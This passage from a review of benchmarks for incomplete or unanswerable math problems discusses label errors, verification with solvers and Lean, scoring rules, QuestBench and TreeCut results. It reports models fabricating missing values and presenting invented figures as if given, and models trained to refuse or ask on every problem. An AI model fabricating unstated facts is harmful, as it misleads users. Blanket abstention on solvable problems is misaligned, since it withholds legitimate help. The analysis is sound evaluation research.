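which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when most edits are good. Across both models, about 77% of edits were correct. Two reviewers who each approved 77% at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of them. A kappa of 0.519 then implies that the reviewers actually agreed on about 83%, and disagreed on roughly one edit in six. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the kappa presumably describes their judgements before that. For people with relevant expertise who were judging a yes-or-no question, this is a lot of disagreement, and it suggests that some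 labels in the verified test set are also open to dispute.

One of SUM's printed examples is doubtful. The original problem asks for the angle between the hands of a clock at 2:15. In the altered version, the hands form an angle at 2:15, and the question is "What is the previous angle?" SUM labels this unanswerable because the question concerns an unrelated object. The wording is odd, but most readers would take "the previous angle" to mean the one just mentioned and answer 22.5°.

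To see what such errors do to a measured abstention rate, suppose that a test contains 100 supposedly incomplete problems, of which 13 are still solvable. A perfect model abstains on the 87 incomplete ones, solves the other 13 and scores 87%. A timid model that declines nine problems in ten, whether or not they are solvable, scores about 90% and comes out ahead. If a third of the problems were still solvable, as with GPT-4o's edits, the perfect model would score only 67%, and the timid one would still score 90%. More generally, if a fraction e of the problems is still solvable, and a model abstains at rate a on incomplete problems and rate b on solvable ones, its measured rate is

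m = (1 − e)a + eb.

For models that rarely decline solvable problems, b is close to zero. Label errors lower these models' scores by the same proportion and don't change their ranking, provided the errors are equally common among easy and hard problems. The errors distort comparisons most when a study compares a model that rarely abstains with one that often does, or the same model before and after training to abstain.

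Correcting bad edits is better than estimating their effect. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?*, had GPT-4-turbo remove a crucial condition from GSM8K problems, and three graduate students checked the results. An edit failed if any of them objected. About 85% passed, and the students repaired the rest instead of discarding them. Repairing also keeps the dataset from losing the kinds of problem that models find hard to edit.

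### Checking with solvers and proofs

A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and conditions, could replace some human judgement. Once someone has translated a problem into this form, the solver looks for one solution and then for another with a different answer. If it finds both, a premise is missing. If it proves that no solution exists, the problem is contradictory. For the school problem without the ratio, it might return 110 physics students and then 120, and anybody could check both by arithmetic.

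Tian and colleagues built a detector for defective problems in which a language model translates each problem's conditions into a solver's formal language. The translation is the weak point. With a small Qwen model from 2024, the system solved an average of 78% of the well-defined problems in six collections, so translation errors would have produced many false labels. The system also rejects solvable problems that don't suit the formal language.

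*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used proofs to check problems rewritten from GSM8K and MATH, though with the opposite aim of keeping them solvable. A language model rewrites each problem and screens out any with missing or conflicting conditions. A second model translates it into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and a third searches for a proof of the answer. Lean then checks every step of the proof. Human reviewers audited 2,400 rewritten problems from RePro and competing methods, and agreed with the automatic verdicts in every case. Requiring a proof reduces coverage, and RePro produced a verified problem for 88% of the GSM8K seeds, 59% of the MATH seeds and very few AIME problems. Stronger proof-search models raised these rates.

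The same paper shows that rewriting can break a problem by accident. VarBench, an older method meant to change a problem's numbers while keeping it solvable, produced ill-defined problems about 2% of the time on GSM8K and 3.5% on MATH. Some of these problems were missing a condition.

RePro can safely discard a problem when the prover fails, but a failed search wouldn't be enough to label a problem as missing a premise. To show that a premise is missing, a language model could propose two situations with different answers, like the school before and after ten students switch from chemistry to physics, and Lean could check that both satisfy the conditions. Lean can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English text. RePro has a language model compare the two three times and continues only if the model finds them consistent every time, but RePro describes this check as a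 filter, not a guarantee.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a well-posed problem that was translated incorrectly into Lean. The problem asks for all positive integers k and n for which 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The Lean version uses subtraction of natural numbers, which returns 0 whenever the true result would be negative, so it states a different problem.

Another of its examples is a defective seed problem, apparently from Omni-MATH, one of SUM's source collections. The problem asks for quadratics f(x) = ax² + bx + c with a, b and c all positive, where f equals 17 at two different primes p and q, and 47 at p + q. Because f(p) = f(q), b must equal −a(p + q), which is negative, so no such quadratic exists. A model that called this problem unsolvable would be right, but a test that listed it as well-defined would count the response as over-abstention, meaning a refusal to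 answer a solvable problem. Dataset builders therefore need to check the seed problems as carefully as the edits.

### Pairs, memory and visible edits

Fan and colleagues can compare each problem in their GSM8K and MATH sets with its seed, which they can't do for the formulas or the swapped questions. Pairing matters most for measuring response length. If a model writes 3,000 tokens about an incomplete problem and 1,000 about its seed, the difficulty of the mathematics probably doesn't explain the difference, whereas two unrelated collections might differ in difficulty. Pairs also show whether the model can solve the complete problem, and they expose the timid model described above, since it would decline the seeds too. But several edits of one seed aren't independent observations. ReliableMath's 537 removals come from at most 313 seeds, so its rates are less certain than the number of problems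 suggests.

Using well-known seeds creates a different problem. The original problem may be in a model's training data, and the model may then supply the missing condition from memory. DeepSeek-R1 may have done this with the problem about Kyle's $19.50 book. It wrote that the text gave no discount, considered several explanations, settled on 25% and answered $26. The original GSM8K problem appears to have had the same discount. But 25% is a common discount and makes the book's original price a whole number of dollars, so the model may have guessed correctly.

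One way to find out would be to change the numbers before deleting the condition. At a sale price of $22.40, discounts of 20% and 30% give original prices of exactly $28 and $32, while 25% gives $29.87. If a model still chose 25%, a preference for round prices would not explain it, but the cause could be a general tendency to use 25% rather than memory of this problem. Researchers can also count how often a model's answer to an incomplete problem matches the answer to the seed. In the blackboard problem, a model relying on memory would probably have answered 7. The model that Shi and colleagues quote answered 37, which suggests that it calculated the answer.

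There is some evidence that memory affects results on these seeds. Many small models did worse on RePro's verified rewrites of MATH problems than on the originals. Qwen2-1.5B, for instance, lost 21 percentage points on the easiest level. Other models improved, perhaps because some rewrites were clearer, so the drops can't all be attributed to memory. New problems avoid this issue. The generator TreeCut, for example, builds its own problems as trees of linked quantities and removes a link, but its stories are more formulaic than those people write.

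Editing can also leave a broken sentence that reveals something is missing. Zhou and Liu's group print an edited problem that begins "A robe takes bolts of blue fiber", where the number 2 has clearly dropped out. A model that flags this may be reacting to the broken phrase without having worked out that the total depends on the missing number. Suzanne's "race", by contrast, reads naturally without a stated length. If a dataset contains many clumsy deletions, models will look better at finding missing premises than they are.

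Vague words are a similar clue. In PMC, "some" often replaces a deleted number, but ordinary problems use the word too. In one answerable UMWP problem, Jack receives 3 emails in the afternoon, 6 in the morning and "some more" in the evening, for a total of 10. The evening number is 1, yet Llama 2 declined to answer because the problem didn't give that number. A fair test needs seeds like this one, where a vague word marks the quantity to be found. It also helps if the model that worded the incomplete problems rewords the intact ones, so that its style doesn't distinguish the two. Zhou and Liu's dataset has both controls. Each problem appears in a reworded version and in a version with an unknown x, and each version has an answerable and an unanswerable form.

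## What counts as a good response

Missing-premise problems have no correct number to check against, so graders have to decide which responses to accept. A model can decline to answer and name the missing fact, ask for it, or give an answer that depends on it. In the problem where Janet had some eggs and ate one, the model can point out that the starting number is missing, ask what it was, or answer x − 1, where x is that number.

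Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, asked five models how many tiles with 60-centimetre sides are needed for a living room 6 metres long. The answer depends on the room's width, which the question doesn't give. OpenAI's o3-mini asked for it. Claude 3.7 answered 10, the number of tiles in one row along the length, and never mentioned the width. DeepSeek-R1 also answered 10, after noting that the width was missing. Qwen3 assumed the room was square and answered 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 100 tiles for a square room and 50 for a room 3 metres wide, then asked for the actual width.

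Huang and Qin's group credit only o3-mini with asking for information, but Gemini's reply also included a request for it and showed how the answer depends on the width. Qwen3's reply is harder to judge because it stated its assumption in the working but gave only 100 as the final answer. An assumption is useful to the reader only if it appears next to the answer, since a user who skipped to the end could order the wrong number of tiles.

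Whether a model should ask or make an open assumption depends partly on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. OpenAI (2025), in its published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under these rules, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask questions where appropriate. Under another of OpenAI's rules, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, the assistant should usually attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help. The exceptions are when the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, the request is completely unclear, or the task is too hard to complete reasonably without more information.

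By that standard, a flagged assumption is better than a refusal when there is a natural default and a wrong assumption would do little harm. One of the problems in Huang and Qin's dataset asks how many degrees a pentagon must turn before it coincides with its original position, without saying that the pentagon is regular. "72 degrees, assuming it is regular" would help most people who asked this far more than "the problem cannot be solved." A model could also cover every other case by adding that any other pentagon needs a full turn of 360 degrees. The problem about Beth's cookies has no natural default. "Six each, if 16 people share them" is true, but nothing in the problem suggests 16, and the formula 96/n is more useful because it holds for any number of people.

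A yes-or-no abstention score doesn't capture these distinctions. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models to make no additional assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Under this rule, a model that answers x − 1 to Janet's problem has failed to abstain, although it has assumed nothing. Huang and Qin's group used a judge model to classify each response as either asking for information or directly giving an answer. A response that only explains why the problem has no answer fits neither category. The share of responses that ask a question may therefore understate how often a model responds well.

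*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which is about ambiguous questions in general, uses a better criterion. It accepts a clarifying question or a refusal to answer without more information, and it rejects a response that adopts one interpretation without saying so. Applied to mathematics, this criterion would accept Gemini's reply about the tiles and reject Claude's. It would also accept a clearly flagged assumption, which at least doesn't mislead the user.

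### Scoring a response

In ReliableMath, Xue and colleagues grade each response as a success, a refusal or a failure. A success is a correct answer to a solvable problem or an explicit statement that an unsolvable problem is unsolvable. A refusal is "I don't know" in response to either kind of problem, and everything else is a failure. They rank refusals between successes and failures but give them no partial credit. They report the refusal rate separately and use it only to compare models with similar success rates.

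The success rate itself combines two judgements. GPT-5, acting as the judge, decides whether the reasoning is acceptable, and a fixed rule checks the final answer. On unsolvable problems, the judge accepts reasoning that identifies the flaw. If sₚ is the share of responses with acceptable reasoning and sₒ the share with a correct final answer, then

success rate = (sₚ + sₒ) / 2,

and the overall score is the average of the success rates on solvable and unsolvable problems. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-R1 had an sₚ of 59.8% and an sₒ of zero on the unsolvable problems, for a success rate of 29.9%. In other words, it got credit for nearly a third of the unsolvable problems even though none of its final answers called a problem unsolvable. This may be fair as a measure of reasoning, but it overstates what a user who reads only the final answer would learn.

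Liu and Liu's group report separately how often a model abstains, how often it gives the right reason, how often it solves answerable problems, and how many tokens it uses. On SUM, for instance, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B abstained on 54.2% of the unanswerable problems and gave a correct reason on 48.2%. Their figures for five unmodified models on SUM and UMWP imply that 7% to 15% of abstentions came with a wrong reason. These would include cases like the blackboard problem, where abstaining was right but the stated reason, that there were infinitely many solutions, was wrong.

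Scoring the reason is also difficult, because GPT-4o wrote only one reference explanation for each problem. If the reference for the blackboard problem mentions only the first number, a judge might reject a response that correctly identifies the length of the list as missing. The reference should list every fact that would make the problem solvable, or the judge should at least be told that there may be several.

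Graders also need a category for responses that never finish. Liu and Liu's group stopped each response at 10,000 tokens. On a sample of SUM's unanswerable problems, the small reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained 16.9% of the time, made up an answer 27.8% of the time and reached no conclusion 55.3% of the time. Someone who saw only the abstention rate might assume that the model made up answers to the other 83%.

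### Models that always abstain

A model that calls every problem unsolvable scores 100% on the incomplete problems in a test and 0% on the well-defined ones. Huang and Qin's group produced a model much like this when they trained a small Qwen model on incomplete problems paired with responses that asked for clarification. It asked for clarification on every test problem and solved none. A second version, whose training also included well-defined problems with solutions, asked for clarification on 78% of the missing-premise problems made from MATH and 4% of the well-defined ones. It solved 73% of the well-defined problems.

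The way a study combines its results can hide this kind of over-abstention. Huang and Qin's group report an overall accuracy that counts a response as right if it asks about an incomplete problem or doesn't ask about a well-defined one. Their percentages imply that the MATH part of the test has 614 incomplete problems (380 missing a premise and 234 missing a question) and 243 well-defined ones. A model that always asked would score 614/857, or 72%. The best of the five commercially available reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-plus, scored 67%. If the two kinds of problem had equal weight, the model that always asked would score 50% and Qwen3-plus 77%.

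This accuracy also gives a model credit for not asking about a well-defined problem, even if its answer is wrong. The version trained on both kinds of problem scored 88%, well above Qwen3-plus, but left more than a quarter of the well-defined MATH problems unsolved.

Equal weighting, which ReliableMath uses, has limitations too. A program that printed "unsolvable" for every problem, with no reasoning, would presumably get half marks on the unsolvable problems and none on the others, for an overall score of 25%. GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt scored 24.8%, but it got most of its marks by solving problems. Reporting results for incomplete and well-defined problems separately, with a solution rate for the well-defined ones, makes more sense.

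### QuestBench and the missing value

QuestBench removes much of the judgement from grading by having the model choose which question to ask. Li and colleagues describe each problem by its variables, the values each may take, the constraints that connect them, the values already known, and a target variable. In Janet's problem, the variables are the eggs she had (x₀), the eggs she ate (x₁) and the eggs she has now (y). The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, the only known value is x₁ = 1, and the target is y.

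A variable counts as known if the problem gives its value or the value follows from the constraints and the other known values. The problem is underspecified if the target isn't known. A sufficient set is a group of variables that would determine the target if their values were known. In Janet's problem, x₀ alone is a sufficient set. Most problems in QuestBench also need only one more value, and Li's group calls these 1-sufficient.

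One way to find the missing value is to work backward from the target. Suppose Beth's problem gives the number of people but not the number of batches. The number of cookies per person depends on the total number of cookies and the number of people. The number of people is known, so the next step is to find the total, which depends on the number of batches and the number of cookies in each. Each batch has 24 cookies, but the number of batches is neither given nor possible to work out, so a good response asks for it. Asking for the total would also work.

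A solver could also guess. If there are N possible questions, s of which are correct, and the solver never repeats a guess, the expected number of guesses needed to reach a correct one is

E = (N + 1) / (s + 1).

When the questions are in random order, the s correct ones divide the order into s + 1 gaps, and each of the N − s wrong ones is equally likely to fall in any gap. On average, (N − s)/(s + 1) wrong questions come before the first correct one, and adding 1 for the correct guess gives the formula. In Janet's problem, the options are to ask for x₀, ask for x₁ or say that no question is needed. Only the first is correct, so E = 4/2 = 2. When Beth's problem lacks the number of batches, two of its five options are correct, and E is again 2. When it lacks the number of people, only one of the five is correct, and E is 3.

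QuestBench withholds values from its math problems, but this approach also works for some problems where a relationship has been removed. In the school problem without the ratio between chemistry and physics students, the number of chemistry students would be enough to determine the number of physics students, although the original problem stated neither number.

Li's group built the grade-school set from a version of GSM8K with an irrelevant fact added to each problem. Annotators solved the problems, and the team discarded any that were ambiguous or whose published answer didn't match the annotator's. Three annotators then translated each remaining problem into variables and equations, and a program checked that the equations gave the right answer. The team withheld one necessary value along with the irrelevant ones. If Beth's problem had also mentioned how many eggs she used, for example,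 both that number and the number of people would be missing, and the model would have to recognise that it needs only the number of people. One version of the set presents the problems as equations, and another presents them in words.

The results below show how often each model picked a correct question. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and their prompts included no worked examples or instruction to reason step by step.

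| Model | Math in words | Math as equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 98.0% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 96.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 94.7% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 96.7% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

In the logic problems, the model has to find the fact that would settle a claim about an imaginary person, given rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn." In the planning problems, it has to find out how some blocks are arranged before it can choose the shortest way to rearrange them. The best models got over 90% on the math word problems but only 40% to 50% on logic and planning. Problem size probably explains much of the difference. The math problems have 3.5 variables on average, the logic problems 38 and the planning problems 46. A simple program that searched up to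 five steps deep found a correct question for every math problem, but for only 81% of the logic problems and 27% of the planning problems.

It is unclear how well random guessing would do on the math problems. With an average of 3.5 variables, the formula gives at most 2.25 expected guesses, but Li's group report an average of about 5, so the two figures must be based on different counts.

Li's group also tested whether models picked the wrong question because they couldn't solve the underlying problem. They restored a missing value, had the models solve the completed problems, and then looked only at the problems each model had solved. On planning problems, GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the question rose from 24.5% to 33.4%. On logic problems, it stayed at 27.4% because GPT-4o had passed the test on every problem, so the filter removed nothing. That test was easy to pass, because a claim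 about Alice is either true or false and a model only had to solve one completed version of a problem for it to count. The planning result is better evidence that solving a complete problem doesn't guarantee picking the right question, since GPT-4o still chose wrongly about two times in three.

Multiple choice makes the task easier because the options show the model that something may be missing and list the quantities it could ask about. "No questions needed" is always an option, but it is never correct in the math and logic sets, so those sets can't measure over-abstention.

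Another experiment by Li's group shows how much this help may matter. They mixed complete and incomplete problems and had the models either solve each one or answer "not sure". On the math word problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored an F1 of only 36.8% for identifying the incomplete ones, although it had picked the right question 84.7% of the time. About half of the problems were incomplete, so a model that always answered "not sure" would have scored about 67%. Of the eight models tested without examples or step-by-step instructions, only Gemma 2 9B beat that score, and it was the least accurate of the eight at picking the right question.

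### Asking without a list of options

Huang and Qin's group designed their dataset, CRITIC-math, to test whether models ask without such help. They had DeepSeek-R1 split problems from MATH and the easier part of Omni-MATH into premises and a goal, remove one premise or the goal, and rewrite the rest as ordinary text. R1 also checked the results, and three doctoral students reviewed 128 of the incomplete problems, disagreeing with R1 on five.

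When the five reasoning models received only the text of a missing-premise problem, they asked for information 19% to 34% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the problem. Explicitly inviting them to ask raised this to 44% to 56%. Without the invitation, they asked for information on at most 4% of the well-defined problems, which can be solved as written.

R1, the judge, found that between 86% and 95% of the questions about missing premises would have filled the gap. These figures call for some caution because R1 also wrote the problems and was one of the models tested. Still, they suggest that the models had more trouble deciding to ask than working out what to ask, which would explain why they do so much better on QuestBench's math problems.

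A single question doesn't show what the model would do with the reply. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) continues the conversation in AskBench, a benchmark built partly from MATH problems. A language model removes one or more important details, or makes them vague, and lists what is missing. The model under test can then ask anything, and a judge model plays the user, revealing only the details the tested model asks for. If Beth's problem lacked both the number of batches and the number of people, asking about the people would not reveal the number of batches.

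Zhao and colleagues measure the accuracy of the final answer, how often the model has obtained every missing detail before answering, and how often it asks an unnecessary question after it has them all. A model that always asks for more would do badly on the third measure, and it must still give an answer in the last turn.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends QuestBench to problems with several missing values. It measures how much is missing with k, the smallest number of variables whose values would settle the answer in every case. Suppose the hidden answer is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and the model can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. Telling all four animals apart takes all three questions, so k is 3. If the animal is a shark, though, the question about gills is enough.

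The models they tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A version of QuestBench's grade-school equations with several missing values was too easy for current models, so the team wrote a harder version with more variables and longer chains of dependence. Logic problems remained difficult. The models almost always recognised that something was missing, but with two missing values they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. When they had to name the missing variables without knowing how many there were, no model got the exact set right more than 40% of the time for two variables or 20% for three. Telling them the number helped only a little.

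Huang and Zhang's group also score whether the model has enough information separately from whether its answer is right. Suppose Beth's problem lacks the number of batches and the number of people. A model could ask only about the people, be told there are 16, guess four batches and correctly answer 6 without the information to justify it. In an existing medical test called MediQ, one model did answer 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete description alone. To make guessing less effective, the group repeat each problem with every possible hidden answer, so a model that always gives the most likely one fails on the rest.

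Their separate score also shows when a model stops asking too soon. On the extended grade-school problems, models that could ask for only one value at a time often stopped early and guessed the answer.

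## How models invent the missing value

Guessing is only one way a model can fail on a problem that lacks a condition. Liu and colleagues sorted the responses of five reasoning models into three types. In a correct abstention, the model finishes its reasoning and answers "I don't know" or explains why the problem has no answer. In what they call a hallucinated answer, it finishes and gives some other final answer. In "cognitive fixation", it is still reasoning when it reaches the 10,000-token limit.

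Their example of a hallucinated answer concerns an appliance sold through a television advertisement for three payments of $29.98. The question is how much a buyer saves this way. The model's reasoning trace adds a one-time shipping and handling charge of $9.99 that isn't in the problem, and its final answer is 6. The payments come to $89.94 and the charge brings the total to $99.93, so the 6 is presumably a saving of six cents on a shop price of $99.99. The trace mentions the charge in the same sentence as the payments, as if both came from the advertisement, so a reader without the problem couldn't tell which figure the model had made up.

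Another problem asks for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)], where ⊗ is an operation on two nonzero numbers that the problem never defines. One response abstained because the definition was missing. Another mentioned that the problem might lack information, then raised the possibility that the operation was associative, which would make the answer 0. It kept returning to the same sentence of the problem until it ran out of tokens.

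The table shows how often each type occurred on 284 unanswerable competition mathematics problems from SUM and 300 unanswerable grade-school problems from UMWP.

| Model | SUM: abstained | SUM: gave an answer | SUM: ran out | UMWP: abstained | UMWP: gave an answer | UMWP: ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 30.7% | 53.3% | 16.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
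| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 80.0% | 18.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 82.3% | 17.3% | 0.3% |

On the competition problems (SUM), all five models failed more often by running out of tokens than by giving an answer. On the grade-school problems (UMWP), they usually finished, and most of their failures were made-up answers. The lower rate of made-up answers on SUM therefore doesn't mean that harder problems make models more careful. R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 28% of the SUM problems and 53% of the UMWP problems, but among the responses it finished, the rates were 62% and 63%.

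Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models abstain more and make up fewer answers. The first claim is better supported than the second. On UMWP, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained only slightly more often than the 7B version, but it gave an answer to 50% of the problems, compared with 36% for the smaller model. The 7B version ran out of tokens 16% of the time, while the 14B version almost never did.

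The middle category also includes more than made-up values, because a correct formula such as x − 1 for Janet's eggs would fall into it. Both datasets contain defects other than missing premises, so the table can't show how often a model made up a value because a premise was missing.

### Cutting a tree of prices

A cleaner test needs problems that all have the same defect. *TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) generates such problems with a program instead of editing existing ones. Each problem is about the prices of dishes, and the program represents it as a tree. Every node except the root is the price of a dish. An edge between two prices is a linear relation between them, and an edge from the root to a price means that the problem states that price outright.

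In Ouyang's example, a burger costs $14. Three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, three pies cost $12 less than three burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. How much is the sandwich? The path through the tree runs from the root to the burger, then to the egg, then to the sandwich:

- burger = 14
- 3 × egg = 2 × 14 − 4 = 24, so an egg costs $8
- sandwich = 3 × 8 − 13 = 11

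The pie is on a side branch and has no bearing on the answer. To make the problem unanswerable, the program cuts one edge on the path, here the sentence relating eggs to burgers. What remains is

sandwich = 3 × egg − 13,

which is one equation in two unknowns. If an egg costs $7, the sandwich costs $8, and if an egg costs $9, it costs $14. The program in fact gives every dish a whole-number price from $5 to $15, but the problem doesn't mention this. Even a reader who knew the rule would be left with four possible prices for the sandwich: $5, $8, $11 and $14.

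This method avoids the labelling errors that affect edited problems. Only one path connects any two nodes in a tree, so cutting any edge on the path between the root and the price in the question separates them. The separated part has one fewer relation than it has prices, and choosing any value for one of its prices fixes all the others. Nobody has to check whether the problem is still solvable. The program can also vary the structure of a problem, including the number of steps from the root to the price in the question, which Ouyang calls the problem's depth. The sandwich problem has a depth of 3.

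The prompt told the models to answer "unknown" if the conditions were not sufficient. A response counted as correct if the word "unknown" appeared after the last occurrence of "answer", and otherwise as a hallucination. This rule could occasionally misclassify a response, such as one that ends with "cannot be determined".

Ouyang published the results twice. The preprint, from February 2025, used 100 problems for each depth. In it, GPT-4o's fabrication rate rose from 14% at depth 2 to 61% at depth 8, while o3-mini's was highest on the shortest problems, at 42%. The conference version used 500 problems for each depth and gives 12% and 64% for GPT-4o and 44% for o3-mini, although its conclusion still repeats the preprint's 61% and 42%. With only 100 problems, chance could easily produce differences of two or three points.

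The table below uses the conference version. "With examples" means the prompt also contained three answerable and three unanswerable problems with full solutions. "Twins solved" is the share of 100 answerable problems of the same kind, with no edge cut, that the model solved without examples.

| Depth | GPT-4o fabricated | GPT-4o, with examples | GPT-4o, twins solved | o3-mini fabricated | o3-mini, with examples | o3-mini, twins solved |
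|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 18.4% | 99% | 44.0% | 3.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 28.8% | 94% | 25.2% | 2.4% | 100% |
| 6 | 47.4% | 41.8% | 85% | 19.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| 8 | 64.0% | 51.0% | 84% | 25.6% | 3.0% | 100% |

Weak arithmetic explains none of o3-mini's failures, since it solved every twin. GPT-4o failed on 16% of the twins at depth 8 but fabricated answers to 64% of the cut problems, so difficulty with long calculations can explain only a small part of its failures.

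Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, solved only 5% of the complete twins at depth 8, so its failure to notice missing conditions there is hard to interpret. It also answered "unknown" about as often when nothing was missing (16% of the twins and 14% of the cut problems at depth 6), which suggests that it couldn't tell them apart. Qwen2.5 72B's failures are more informative, because it solved 95% of the twins at depth 2 and still fabricated answers to 60% of the cut problems.

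Ouyang then varied the structure of the problems for GPT-4o alone. The model invented the missing value more often when the problem included two irrelevant prices, and also when dishes had compound names, such as "a burger at Bistro Nice" instead of "a burger".

How often GPT-4o fabricated an answer also depended on the position of the cut. At a depth of 8, it did so on more than 60% of the problems when three to six relations remained between the cut and the price in the question, and on more than 70% when five remained. The rate was below 50% when only one or two remained, or when the cut removed the starting price itself. This is probably because a gap at either end is easier to find. A solver working backward from the question soon reaches a nearby gap, and a solver working forward notices immediately if the starting price is missing. A gap in the middle has a long stretch of valid calculation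 on both sides.

### The same dish at another restaurant

In the responses Ouyang prints, the two models reached their numbers differently. In one problem given to o3-mini, a pizza and three lasagnas cost $48 at Taste Good Cuisine. At Urban Plate, a lasagna costs $6, and three lasagnas and three pizzas cost $63. The model had to find the price of a lasagna at Taste Good Cuisine. It correctly worked out that a pizza at Urban Plate costs $15. It then wrote that such puzzles commonly assume that dishes with the same name cost the same everywhere, used $15 as the price of a pizza at Taste Good Cuisine, and answered $11.

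This assumption contradicts the problem. If it held for pizzas, it should also hold for lasagnas, but o3-mini's answer makes a lasagna cost $11 at one restaurant and $6 at the other. Applying it to both dishes would give 15 + 3 × 6 = $33 for an order that costs $48. Unlike the answer 37 in the blackboard problem, this answer would have failed a simple check against the text. Ouyang read 20 of o3-mini's fabricated answers at depth 2, and all of them relied on this assumption.

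GPT-4o made a similar substitution without stating it. In one response, it used separate symbols for the price of a fruit tart at each of two restaurants, then substituted one for the other halfway through. The problem gave only three relations among the four prices, but treating the two tart prices as equal added a fourth, and the model calculated that a burger cost $6. In a second response, it used the price of a Greek salad at one restaurant as the price at another. It later calculated that a burger would cost 43/3 dollars, wrote that this seemed unusual, and continued.

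These algebra mistakes may do more harm in a problem with a missing condition than in an ordinary one. In an ordinary problem, a model can solve for the answer and stop. If a condition needed to determine the answer is missing, correct algebra produces no number, so a model that keeps rearranging the equations until it gets one will stop as soon as a mistake produces it. The published responses fit this explanation, but two examples from GPT-4o are too few to establish it.

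The worked examples also affected the two models differently. They reduced o3-mini's fabrication rate to about 3% at every depth, so the model could evidently recognise these gaps but had filled them in anyway. The examples made GPT-4o slightly worse on short problems and only somewhat better on long ones, which Ouyang interprets as a more basic difficulty. However, the examples came from the same generator as the test problems, so they may have taught o3-mini how those problems work as well as that abstaining is acceptable.

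The compound names may be responsible for o3-mini's odd result on short problems. The problems printed from the depth-2 set all involve the same dishes at different restaurants, so the model could assume that a dish costs the same at each one. At depth 2, the program can remove only the starting price, so the model needs to borrow just one price to finish the calculation. Testing o3-mini on short problems with simple names would show whether this assumption accounts for the whole 44%, but Ouyang tested the effect of names only on GPT-4o.

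Sometimes the question includes the missing value. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem about 14 items that Jones sells, with no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the total in dollars couldn't be determined. When it began by stating that Jones sells each item for $3, the model answered $42 without comment. The second answer is defensible, since "given that" can introduce a hypothetical. But in similar tests on reading passages, models sometimes falsely wrote that the passage stated the added fact. A user who includes a wrong number in a question could therefore be told that it came from the source text.

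### Does the prompt imply that an answer exists?

Many tests present a problem like an exam question and ask for a final answer in a box. One objection is that this format implies an answer exists, as it does for schoolchildren, so a model that gives one is only following the prompt. If that explained the failures, telling the model that a problem might be unsolvable should remove them.

Xue and colleagues compared two prompts on the 1,102 unsolvable problems in ReliableMath. The standard prompt tells the model to solve the problem step by step and box its final answer. The other prompt adds that the model can write "it's unsolvable" in the box if the question is unsolvable, and can say so if it doesn't know the answer to a solvable question. With the second prompt, DeepSeek-R1 called 54.89% of the problems unsolvable in its final answer, up from none. The rate for o3-mini rose from 0.08%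 to 29.31%.

In the table, the first two columns show how often the judge model classified the reasoning as identifying the flaw. The next two show how often the final answer was that the problem is unsolvable. The last two show the share of solvable problems with a correct final answer.

| Model | Flaw in reasoning: standard | Flaw in reasoning: permission | "Unsolvable" in answer: standard | "Unsolvable" in answer: permission | Solvable, correct: standard | Solvable, correct: permission |
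|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.8% | 70.8% | 0.0% | 54.9% | 74.8% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini | 14.6% | 25.8% | 0.1% | 29.3% | 66.4% | 71.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.7% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.7% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 37.8% | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 27.3% | 0.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

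The zeros under the standard prompt probably exaggerate the problem. If the rule for checking final answers searches for the word "unsolvable", it could miss a boxed answer such as "not enough information". The standard prompt also doesn't tell the model how to report that a problem can't be solved. The rise from 0% to 55% therefore reflects both a real change in behaviour and a change in which answers the rule could recognise.

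The rate at which GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw rose from 10% to 27% with the second prompt (first pair of columns). Mentioning unsolvable problems evidently prompts a model to look for flaws, as well as permitting it to report those it has already noticed. A person asking for help with a real calculation seldom gives such a hint.

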